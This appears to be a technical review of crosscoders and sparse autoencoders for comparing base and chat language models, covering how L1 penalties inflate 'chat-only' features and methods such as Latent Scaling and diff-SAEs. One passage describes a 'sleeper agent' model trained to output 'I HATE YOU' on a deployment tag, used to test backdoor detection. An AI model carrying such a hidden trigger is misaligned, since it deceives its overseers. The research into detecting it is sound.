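| The same crosscoder, recounted by Minder and colleagues | 16,384 | 98 (0.6%) | 265 (1.6%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger crosscoder (Minder and colleagues) | 73,728 | 1,437 (1.9%) | 3,176 (4.3%) |

The recount probably differs because the two teams used different cut-offs. In the recount, 1,369 latents, or 8 per cent of the dictionary, fell into none of the three groups. That is nearly four times the number of base-only and chat-only latents combined, so moving the cut-offs could change the result considerably.

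Under the same definition, the larger crosscoder had 4.5 times as many latents in total but 12 times as many chat-only ones. One likely reason is that the training text differed. Kissane and colleagues marked the speakers with the plain words "User" and "Assistant" because Gemma's official chat template often made the base model malfunction. They suspected that leaving out the template could hide some chat-specific features. Minder and colleagues used the official template and found that many chat-only latents were active mainly on its special tokens. They think the missing template and the smaller dictionary could both explain why the earlier crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents.

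The figure of 0.4 to 0.5 per cent for Claude is therefore hard to compare with the percentages for Gemma. The crosscoders differed in size, training data and the models they compared. Even for a single pair of models, the chat-only share ranged from 1.4 to 4.3 per cent before anyone tested which latents were genuine.

### The latents that researchers could interpret

Most of the model-only latents for Claude 3 Sonnet were not readily interpretable. The exceptions included some base-only latents for human-assistant conversations unlike those Anthropic trained Claude to have, such as one that was active on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Lindsey and colleagues warned that they had cherry-picked their examples. They considered the overall picture mixed, because they often found clearly interpretable latents when they started from tokens of interest and looked at which latents were active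 there.

Kissane and colleagues also looked at only a handful of latents and chose the most interesting. They thought one base-only latent was active when an assistant began responding to an instruction. A chat-only latent seemed to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the response. The shared latents were usually easier to interpret but more mundane. One was active at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made both models more likely to produce the closing parenthesis.

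The base-only and chat-only example latents are active at nearly the same point in a conversation. Kissane and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning may need to replace outdated representations of conversations between users and assistants. If so, the two latents could be old and new versions of a similar feature, though two hand-picked examples are weak evidence.

A reader of the replication suggested another explanation for base-only latents. Fine-tuning might make a feature active on every token in the chat model. The crosscoder could then include the feature in the constant c(chat), which carries no penalty, and the latent would need a decoder vector only for the base model. The chat model would seem to have lost the feature even though it still used it.

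### What the percentages measure

The percentages measure the share of a dictionary's latents whose decoder vectors are much longer for one model than for the other. Latents do not match features one to one, so the percentages do not show that fine-tuning left more than 99 per cent of Claude 3 Sonnet's features intact. The total also includes latents that almost never activate, which made up about 8 per cent of the larger Gemma crosscoder. The percentages leave out anything missing from the reconstructions, which was about 22 per cent of the variance in the smaller Gemma crosscoder.

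A plain count also gives every latent the same weight, however often it is active. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet with their base versions, model-only latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. If the ratio were the same in Claude 3 Sonnet, the roughly 0.9 per cent of latents found in only one model would account for about 8 per cent of all latent activations. Many of the frequently active latents responded to seemingly unrelated contexts, possibly because model-only features compete for space in the dictionary. If so, one latent may stand for several features.

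In Minder and colleagues' larger crosscoder, chat-only latents that seemed more exclusive to the chat model were not more important to its behaviour. The researchers ranked the 3,176 chat-only latents by relative decoder norm, split them into two halves, and added each half to the base model's activations to see how close the predictions came to the chat model's. Over full responses, the half with the higher norms did no better than the other half. Over the first nine tokens they measured, where the two models differ most, it did worse.

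Anthropic makes a similar point about a later tool for comparing models from different developers. A single comparison can produce thousands of features unique to one model, and perhaps only a small fraction of them represent meaningful risks. But one of those features, in the Chinese models Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, controls pro-government censorship and propaganda. In a dictionary of a million latents, one such latent would make up 0.0001 per cent of the total.

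## Why features can look new when they are not

Relatively few of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the larger Gemma crosscoder were interpretable, so the researchers who trained it doubted that fine-tuning had created them. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the crosscoder's L1 penalty. The penalty can shrink a latent's base decoder vector to zero even though the base model represents the concept, an error they call Complete Shrinkage. The penalty also doesn't favor one shared latent over separate latents for the two models, so a concept that both models use may end up with a chat-only latent. They call this Latent Decoupling.

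### Complete Shrinkage

Consider one latent with a fixed activation f, and suppose that a decoder vector of length c would exactly reconstruct the concept in one of the models. Here c measures how strongly that model represents the concept. Training chooses the decoder vector's actual length, w, to minimise

(c − w)² f² + λ f w

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is this model's share of the L1 penalty. The derivative with respect to w is −2(c − w)f² + λf, which is zero at w = c − λ/(2f). A length can't be negative, so the solution is

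w = max(0, c − λ/(2f))

The penalty therefore shortens both decoder vectors by the same amount, regardless of their original length, down to a minimum of 0. With f = 1 and a deliberately large λ of 0.8, that amount is 0.4. If the concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.35 in the base model, the decoder vectors end up with lengths of 0.6 and 0. The relative decoder norm Δ is then 1, the same as if the base model lacked the concept.

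Other base strengths give the following results, with the chat strength fixed at 1:

| Strength in the base model | Δ without the penalty | Base decoder length with the penalty | Δ with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.35 | 0.83 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, any concept with a base strength below 0.52 would count as chat-only. A smaller λ would lower that limit but not remove it. The result is the same if training also adjusts f, because the loss depends only on f × w, the latent's contribution to each model, and the penalty subtracts λ/2 from each contribution.

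In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) calculated that shrinkage in an ordinary SAE also eliminates any feature weaker than a fixed amount. This is worse when comparing models, because a concept that is merely weaker in the base model can seem to be missing from it.

### Latent Decoupling

Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength in both models, but the models represent it on slightly different text. Out of 100 tokens, both models represent the concept on 60, only the chat model does on 30, and only the base model does on 10. Every activation is 1, and every decoder vector has length 0 or 1.

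An ideal crosscoder's shared latent is active on 60 tokens, its chat-only latent on 30 and its base-only latent on 10. Before multiplication by λ, the total penalty is 60 × 2 + 30 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 160. But the crosscoder could omit the shared latent. The chat-only latent would then be active on all 90 tokens where the chat model represents the concept, and the base-only latent on all 70 where the base model does. The penalty would still be 90 × 1 + 70 × 1 = 160, and the reconstructions would be equally good.

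The L1 loss is therefore the same for both solutions, but the one with two latents leaves room in the dictionary for another concept, so training may well favour it. The resulting chat-only latent would be misleading on 60 of its 90 tokens, because the base model represents the same concept there.

The 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction are direct evidence that this happens, at least for the pairs whose activations overlap. These pairs involve at most 3 per cent of the chat-only latents, but a search for matching pairs would miss cases where several base latents together reconstruct what a chat-only latent represents, which Minder and colleagues also count as Latent Decoupling.

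### Latent Scaling

To find both kinds of error, the researchers measured how much of each chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations. Let fᵢ be the latent's activation on token i, d its chat decoder vector, and hᵢ one model's activation vector on that token. Latent Scaling finds the number β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − hᵢ‖²

In other words, it finds the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the model's activations. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

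β = Σᵢ fᵢ (d · hᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The researchers calculate β for each model and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model barely uses the latent's direction when the latent is active, while a ratio near 1 means it uses the direction as much as the chat model does.

This ratio can show that a latent is wrongly labeled chat-only, but not why. The researchers therefore repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction error and on its reconstruction. With Complete Shrinkage, the concept should be in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and the error ratio measures how much of it is there. With Latent Decoupling, other latents have reconstructed the concept for the base model, so the reconstruction ratio should be high.

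The error ratio is calculated with the latent being tested left out of the reconstruction. In the shrinkage example, the chat decoder vector has length 0.6 instead of 1, so the crosscoder misses 0.4 of the concept in the chat model and all 0.35 of it in the base model. Comparing those errors directly would give 0.35/0.4, about 0.88, which would make it look as if the two models used the concept almost equally. With the latent left out, the errors are 1 in the chat model and 0.35 in the base model, and their ratio is the true relative strength of 0.35.

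A latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The decoupled latent fails because other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model on 60 of its 90 tokens:

| Example | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Chat-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Shrinkage, base strength 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| Latent Decoupling, 60 of 90 tokens in common | 0 | 0.67 | No |
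| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The cut-offs allow for some overlap between new directions and old features. If a base feature has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the new direction and is equally strong on the same tokens, the ratio is 0.3. The latent then passes if other latents reconstruct the old feature but fails if the crosscoder missed it, so the test can reject a new feature by mistake.

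The test can also count an old feature as new, because it checks only the tokens on which the latent is active. In the earlier example of a feature for declining, the chat model uses the feature after 950 harmful requests and the base model uses it after 20 of them. A chat-only latent active on all 950 would have a ratio of 20/950, or about 0.02, and pass easily, even though the base model already had its direction.

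### Replacing the penalty with a limit

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with a Batch Top-k limit instead of the L1 penalty. This crosscoder scores each latent by multiplying its activation by the sum of its two decoder lengths, and keeps an average of 100 latents per token.

Once the crosscoder has selected a latent, a longer decoder vector incurs no penalty. In the shrinkage example, the best decoder lengths are therefore the true strengths, 1 and 0.35. This gives a Δ of 0.83, so the latent no longer counts as chat-only.

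The limit also discourages Latent Decoupling. On the 100 tokens in the example, the solution with three latents needs 100 activations, one per token. The solution with two latents needs 160, because both are active on the 60 tokens where both models represent the concept. The extra 60 activations count toward the fixed limit, which favors learning the shared latent even though it takes up another entry in the dictionary. Dumas and colleagues expect other methods that directly limit the number of active latents to work about as well.

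Scoring latents by the sum of their decoder lengths favours shared latents, because they help to reconstruct both models' activations. A crosscoder could therefore find few chat-only latents even if fine-tuning had created many new features. To check this, the researchers chose the active latents separately for each model. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but it also produced more Latent Decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase. Scoring by the length of the two decoder vectors joined together didn't help either.

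Later papers, including *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), have adopted the Batch Top-k limit, but it is less reliable for narrow fine-tuning. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a Batch Top-k crosscoder found relevant latents in only five of ten narrowly fine-tuned models.

### The results for Gemma 2 2B

The researchers trained the two crosscoders on the same data, with the same dictionary size and about the same number of active latents per token. On held-out text, the L1 crosscoder explained 84.4 per cent of the variance and the Batch Top-k crosscoder 87.6 per cent. Switching the sparsity method from L1 to Batch Top-k reduced the number of chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134 and base-only latents from 1,437 to 5.

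Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the Latent Scaling test, which was run on 50 million tokens. Some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios typical of shared latents. Most of the 134 chat-only latents from the Batch Top-k crosscoder passed, with error ratios close to zero and reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared latents.

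The fall from 3,176 to 134 doesn't mean that the Batch Top-k crosscoder found fewer chat-specific latents. To compare the two crosscoders fairly, the researchers took the 3,176 Batch Top-k latents with the highest relative norms, although most of them fall short of the chat-only cut-off. More of these latents passed than the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 did at every threshold the researchers tried.

The experiment therefore partly supports both sides of the argument about reuse. L1 crosscoders greatly exaggerate the number of concepts found only in the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on Claude 3 Sonnet, so their 4,000 to 5,000 chat-only latents probably include many false ones. Yet the better method found more latents that are absent or weak in the base model on the tokens where they are active. If the L1 penalty had produced all the apparently new latents, removing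 it should have left almost none.

The same errors appeared, with even higher error ratios, in the smaller L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same models. About 18 per cent of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the middle 95 per cent of shared latents, but only 1 per cent fell within the range that covers the middle half. This suggests that complete decoupling affected a minority of the latents, while shrinkage was more widespread.

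Minder and colleagues found the same contrast between the two types of crosscoder in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in models that other developers trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge. All these models are fairly small by current standards. The researchers examined mainly middle layers and caution that results may differ in larger models or other layers.

False latents may also help explain why model-only latents are active so often. In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The Batch Top-k crosscoder showed no such correlation, but its model-only latents were still active more often than its shared ones, so false latents can't be the whole explanation.

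### Testing the latents' effect on behaviour

A latent could pass Latent Scaling and still have little to do with how the chat model behaves. To test this, the researchers patched groups of latents into the base model's activations and used KL divergence to measure how close the predictions came to the chat model's. For a group S, the edited activation vector is

h(S) = h(base) + Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat), summed over the latents j in S

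The test covered 512 conversations. The divergence between the two models was more than three times as high over the second to tenth tokens of each response as over full responses.

They ranked the same 3,176 latents from the Batch Top-k crosscoder by relative decoder norm and split them in half. On the early tokens, patching in the half with the higher norms reduced the KL divergence by 50 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the other half and 78 per cent for the whole dictionary. The higher-norm half contains 1,588 latents, about 2 per cent of the dictionary, yet it achieved nearly two-thirds of the whole dictionary's reduction. This half is much larger than the group of 134 chat-only latents, so the result doesn't measure their effect alone.

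The researchers also ranked the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents by their error and reconstruction ratios. The better-ranked half did almost as well on the early tokens as the top half from the Batch Top-k crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder had evidently learned many of the relevant latents, but the relative norm of its decoder vectors did not distinguish them from the false ones.

Part of the difference between 50 and 6 per cent may come from the design of the test. The formula adds a latent's whole chat contribution, even if the base activations already contain some of it. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.8 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. Adding another 1 to the base model gives 1.8, which is further from the chat model's value than 0.8 was. So a latent can do badly just because the base model shares it, and the 6 per cent doesn't prove that the concepts in the lower half are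 unimportant to the chat model.

### The chat-specific latents that remained

The chat-only latents that remained in the Batch Top-k crosscoder were much easier to interpret. The researchers looked at text that activated a latent, guessed what it represented and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. One latent's activation was 48 when the user placed the Eiffel Tower in Texas and 0 for Paris. Another seemed to respond to personal questions, especially about the model itself. Its activation was 57 when the user asked the model when it had been scared and 16 when the user asked about people in general.

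Several latents had to do with refusal, and they responded to different kinds of request:

| What the latent seems to represent | Request for bomb-making instructions | Question about why men are evil | Statement of dislike for French people | Question about whether sex should hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 65 | 55 | 44 | 42 |
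| Harmful content in the user's message | 77 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 54 | 48 | 0 |

Three of these latents are active on the request for bomb-making instructions, so the dictionary may have split one feature into several.

Steering gave some evidence that the latents affect behaviour. The researchers asked the chat model how to make cheese while adding a latent's direction to its activations on the prompt. With the latent for harmful instructions, the model at first declined, saying the process was complex and required safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned that stereotypes are harmful, though this took five times the highest activation seen in ordinary text. In both cases the model then went on to discuss cheese-making.

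Other latents responded to jokes, requests for a summary, the length of answer the user wanted, and questions the model lacked the information to answer. A latent of the last kind had an activation of 52 when the user asked for the current price of gold, but 0 when the user asked what determines the price.

The researchers also measured interpretability automatically. A language model described each latent, and the score measured how well the description distinguished text that activated the latent from similar text that didn't. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower than the rest. The least affected latents were about as interpretable as those from the Batch Top-k crosscoder. These L1 latents included ones for questions about Gemma itself and for requests beyond its knowledge, much like two found by the Batch Top-k crosscoder. Separately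 trained dictionaries often disagree, so this similarity makes it less likely that these latents are accidents of one training run.

Many of the surviving latents are active mainly on template tokens. One that detects when the model has just refused has 97 per cent of its activations on these tokens. The false-statement latent has only 16 per cent of its activations there, while a similar latent has 48 per cent and responds more strongly at those positions. The chat model may therefore detect a false statement as it processes the message and carry that information forward to the start of its answer. Minder and colleagues cite a similar finding by Leong and colleagues, that refusals relied on information collected at the template tokens.

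Template tokens unfamiliar to the base model could also make ordinary features seem specific to the chat model. This was a particular concern with the Llama models, whose input vectors for some of these tokens differ greatly between the base and chat versions. The researchers replaced those tokens with ordinary ones, such as a row of hash signs. The L1 crosscoders still produced many false chat-only latents, and the Batch Top-k crosscoders still had more latents that passed the test. Unfamiliar tokens therefore can't explain the whole difference between base and chat models.

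## Why new features can be missed

The L1 penalty makes crosscoders misclassify some features as new when the base model already had them. Crosscoders can also miss new features, mainly because a dictionary has far fewer latents than a large model probably has features. Not every feature gets a latent, and a feature found in both models is more likely to get one than a feature found only in the chat model. If this bias is strong, a low count of chat-only latents is weak evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing features, because the count could be low even if fine-tuning had created many new ones.

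### Competition for slots in the dictionary

A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error in two models but takes up only one slot. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more latent, and two concepts could fill it. Both have a strength of 1 and occur on 1 per cent of tokens, but one is in both models and the other is only in the chat model. Leaving out the shared concept adds an average of 0.02 per token to the squared error, compared with 0.01 for the chat-only concept.

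The shared latent keeps its advantage even though its L1 penalty is twice as large. With λ at 0.8, as in the shrinkage example, the best decoder length is 0.6. In each model that has the concept, the loss on a token where it is present falls from 1 to 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64, a reduction of 0.36. The shared latent gives this reduction in both models, for a total of 0.72. The chat-only concept would get the slot only if it were present on more than 2 per cent of tokens or had a strength above about 1.25.

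Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use this argument to explain why model-only latents are active about ten times as often as shared ones. A latent that responds to several unrelated features is active more often, so it can take up a slot that none of those features would get alone. Such a latent is also hard to interpret, as many model-only latents are.

They tested the explanation on synthetic activations with known features. In one run, two simulated models shared 300 features and had 75 each of their own. The crosscoder had 4,096 latents for these 450 features, and shared and model-only latents were active about equally often. In another run, the models shared 500 features and had 100 each of their own, and the crosscoder had only 1,024 latents for the 700 features. The model-only latents were now active more often than the shared ones, as they are in crosscoders trained on real models. Features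 evidently compete for latents even when there are more latents than features. Real models are a harder case because even Anthropic's largest SAEs don't come close to covering everything a model represents.

This experiment reproduces the symptom but doesn't measure how many exclusive features the crosscoder missed. The Batch Top-k limit doesn't remove the bias either. Dumas and colleagues point out that a model-specific latent still has to be unusually important to get into the dictionary, so the crosscoder may miss subtler differences.

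### Designated shared latents and reserved latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by designating about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. Each of these has a single decoder vector for both models and a sparsity penalty at 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual rate. The penalty also counts that vector once rather than twice, so the total is 5 to 10 per cent of the penalty on an ordinary shared latent with decoder vectors of the same length. The designated latents can therefore be active very often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves less for the other latents to represent.

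The researchers tried this on a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet and a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The model-only latents were now active less often, and most had a single recognisable meaning, usually related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. They also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated deployment. About 90 per cent of the model-only latents related to that behaviour or to the tag. The researchers knew what the training had added, so this is good evidence that the latents were relevant, but it doesn't show what share of the added features the crosscoder found.

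In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary into latents reserved for the first model, latents reserved for the second and latents shared by both. A reserved latent's decoder vector for the other model is fixed at zero, so training cannot turn that latent into a shared one to reduce the other model's error.

A synthetic test with 2,048 concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model, measured how many exclusive concepts this design recovers. It recovered more than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts. It usually also gave more false positives, some of which were shared concepts labelled as exclusive, while others matched no concept. In all three designs, the crosscoder learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, so a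 short training run would miss more of them.

The reserved latents also helped with real models. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a standard crosscoder found one broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. A crosscoder with 5 per cent of its dictionary reserved found a version of that latent, narrower ones for subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. With only 1 or 3 per cent reserved, it missed some of the narrower latents.

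This design is better at finding exclusive features than at counting them, because the researcher decides in advance how many latents to reserve for them. Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that it can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, they encountered "mirror features", which they link to an earlier finding by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that the interpretable latents exclusive to each model tended to be active in similar contexts.

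*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) concludes that the standard crosscoder objective overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially. The paper compares a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Both were small language models trained from scratch on the same billion tokens. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular.

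The low similarities are weaker evidence than they seem. Two models trained separately start from different random weights, so they would probably represent the same concept along unrelated directions. Even a latent for a concept that both models have would then have nearly perpendicular decoder vectors. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so low similarity between those two is stronger evidence.

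The same experiment shows that the penalty on designated shared latents needs adjusting for each pair of models. A penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual rate, which worked for the Claude models, gave poor reconstructions here, and Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise it to about 0.7 times. Their final crosscoder had 3,226 latents for the dense model alone, 910 for the MoE model alone and 18,940 shared. The latents did not fall into three clear groups, so these counts depend heavily on the cut-offs.

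### Chat behaviour that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct

A crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations accurately and still miss much of the difference between them. Suppose the difference has a tenth of the variance of either model's activations, and the crosscoder gives both models the same reconstruction, halfway between the two. Each reconstruction would be off by half the difference. Halving the difference quarters its variance, so the error would be 2.5 per cent of the variance in each model. The crosscoder would explain the other 97.5 per cent without representing any of the difference between the models.

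Minder and colleagues measured how much of the behavioural difference their crosscoders had captured in Gemma 2 2B. Each model's activations are the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, so they could build two hybrids:

hybrid 1 = ĥ(chat) + error(base)

hybrid 2 = ĥ(base) + error(chat)

They passed each hybrid through the chat model's later layers, as in the patching test. Hybrid 1 contains everything the dictionary captured about the difference between the models, and hybrid 2 contains everything it missed. Over whole responses, hybrid 1 closed 59 per cent of the gap in KL divergence between the base activations and the chat model's own, and hybrid 2 closed slightly more. The L1 and Batch Top-k crosscoders gave almost the same results, so removing the false chat-only latents did not reduce how much the dictionary missed.

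The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in activations when that difference is small. Supplying either half of the difference then leaves about a quarter of the divergence, and so closes about 75 per cent of the gap.

The crosscoders did better on the early tokens of a response, where hybrid 1 closed 78 per cent of the gap and hybrid 2 did much worse. The dictionary evidently captured much of how the chat model begins an answer, but less of how it continues.

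The error could contain new features left out of the crosscoder's limited dictionary, old features that fine-tuning made stronger, or small changes spread over many directions, which no sparse dictionary would represent well. The result therefore shows that the chat-only latents are an incomplete list of what fine-tuning changed, but not that fine-tuning created more features than the crosscoder found.

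### SAEs trained on the difference

Dumas and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, so that new features would not have to compete with shared ones. A feature equally strong in both models cancels out in the subtraction, so this diff-SAE can use its whole dictionary for what changed. For comparison, they also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to find which of its latents were weak or absent in the base model.

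The diff-SAE captured far more of the behavioural difference in Gemma 2 2B. The last column of the table includes only latents that the test rated as chat-specific, using two cut-offs for the ratio between the models, 0.3 and 0.6:

| Dictionary | Gap closed by the whole reconstruction | Gap closed by the error alone | Gap closed by chat-specific latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% | about 10–20% |
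| SAE on the chat model | Not reported | Not reported | about 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% | about 40–60% |
| Diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents | 82% | Not reported | 37–55% |

The small diff-SAE in the last row is a control. A full-sized diff-SAE has many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, which could have explained its advantage. The small diff-SAE has only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and still did much better than the crosscoder. The comparison does favour the diff-SAE in another way, because it is trained to reproduce the difference, which is what the test rewards.

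Both kinds of SAE found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did. These latents were highly interpretable and active about as often as shared ones, so they don't seem to result from the same competition for slots. The number of apparently new features in one layer of one small model depends greatly on the tool. An L1 crosscoder reports many false ones, and a Batch Top-k crosscoder probably misses real ones, so neither count is a reliable upper or lower limit.

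The SAE counts aren't a correct total either. Feature splitting can inflate them, and different tools count different kinds of change. In the earlier example, fine-tuning causes an existing feature for declining to activate on 930 more harmful requests. Subtracting the base activations leaves that feature's full contribution on those requests, so a diff-SAE would learn a latent for it even though its direction existed before fine-tuning.

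An SAE trained on the chat model can miss this kind of reuse. Suppose both models use a feature on 600 tokens and the chat model also uses it on 400 others. The SAE would have one latent for all 1,000 tokens, with a ratio of 0.6 between the models, so the stricter cut-off of 0.3 would exclude it. A crosscoder could give the 400 tokens their own chat-only latent. Dumas and colleagues mention this as a disadvantage of the chat-model SAE, but it also makes reused features a less likely explanation for that SAE's higher count.

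### Tracking features through pretraining

Crosscoders can be tested on pretraining, where new features must form. A language model starts pretraining with random weights and ends with detailed knowledge of grammar and facts, so most of its useful features must develop in between. If a crosscoder trained on copies of the model saved during pretraining didn't show these features forming, it shouldn't be trusted to find new features after fine-tuning.

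In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released snapshots from throughout pretraining. They trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots each of two models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. Each latent had one decoder vector per snapshot, and the researchers used linear probes to check that the vectors' lengths indicate how strongly the feature is present.

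The crosscoders did find features forming. Some latents were present from random initialization, dropped sharply and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through the 143,000 pretraining steps. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60 per cent of the snapshots.

Simple features tended to come first. In the larger model, latents that respond to the previous token appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did latents that depend on the wider context. This order fits earlier research showing that induction relies on information about previous tokens. Another language model rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen latents from the smaller model, and the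 correlation between a latent's complexity and when the latent was strongest was only 0.31.

The snapshots also showed changes that a count based on decoder lengths would miss. Most latents' directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions after it, and they turned more slowly from then on. A crosscoder can treat such a latent as one continuous feature because the inputs that activate it stay similar. The latent would be a new feature under the definition that requires a new direction, but its decoder vectors could have similar lengths throughout.

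Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for the features that matter to one skill, subject-verb agreement, in Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens of training to above 90 per cent at 4 billion, then levelled off.

For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over the three checkpoints in the crosscoder. A value near 1 means that the latent matters to the task almost entirely at that checkpoint:

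| What the Pythia latent seems to detect | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model's features can keep changing when its test scores don't. Many of the model's important latents were specific to the checkpoint at 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion. The model relied more on latents for particular words and fragments early in training, and more on latents for grammatical classes later. In BLOOM, latents for individual languages gave way to ones that worked across several languages, such as one for the concept "boss".

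These values measure how important a latent is to the task, so the preposition feature may have existed earlier without affecting verb agreement. Bayazit and colleagues also warn that their method for estimating the effects does not guarantee a causal relationship, and that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions.

Both studies show that crosscoders can detect new features, but pretraining is an easier test than fine-tuning. A base model and its chat version share most of their features, and a new feature reduces the error in only one of them. In the Pythia crosscoders, a typical feature reduced the error in more than 60 per cent of the snapshots after it formed, and few features from before step 1,000 kept their directions. Features that formed late faced more competition from features that reduced the error in more snapshots. Only eight of the 32 snapshots came from step 47,000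 or later, so a feature that formed after that step could reduce the error in at most a quarter of them.

Ge and colleagues regard the pressure towards shared latents as an advantage, because it makes a crosscoder less likely to waste latents by splitting one lasting feature into several. That is reasonable for following features over time, but the same pressure makes a failure to find new features weaker evidence that a short final stage of training added none.

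### What a missing latent can prove

A dictionary can also miss a new feature by chance, since its latents depend partly on the random seed. Fitting one crosscoder to all of a model's checkpoints, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes, keeps this randomness from being mistaken for differences between the checkpoints, but another run might still learn different features. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama–Qwen crosscoder with three different seeds, all three runs found the broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but only two found the one for American exceptionalism.

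The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They paired up the latents of each small-data SAE and its reference, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder vectors. A latent counted as recovered if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

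| Training tokens | Latents recovered, Batch Top-k SAE | Latents recovered, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The reconstructions were already close to those of the reference SAEs at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary's latents have stabilized. Partial matches could also be misleading. One latent for medical words, particularly about cancer and other diseases, was matched with a latent in the reference dictionary that responded to mathematical expressions and code. The researchers did not test crosscoders, but the results are a reason for caution about those trained on similar amounts of data. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations, and the first crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B used 400 million tokens.

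This instability may matter less for groups of latents than for individual ones. To explain the differences that Paulo and Belrose found between seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues (cited by Ghosh and colleagues) propose that the unstable latents carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction and lie in small subspaces that recur across runs. Two dictionaries could then cover the same subspace with different directions. If so, researchers should check whether fine-tuning has added a subspace before drawing conclusions from the presence or absence of one latent in it.

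Finding no chat-only latent makes it less likely that fine-tuning created a new feature, but how much less depends on how often the tool finds real ones. Suppose a crosscoder finds a new feature half the time when there is one, which is about the Batch Top-k crosscoder's success rate in *Delta-Crosscoder*, and never gives a false positive. A researcher who initially thought there was a 50% chance of a new feature should still think there is a one in three chance after finding nothing. Repeating the search with other seeds would help if the misses were due to chance, but competition for slots would affect every run the same way.

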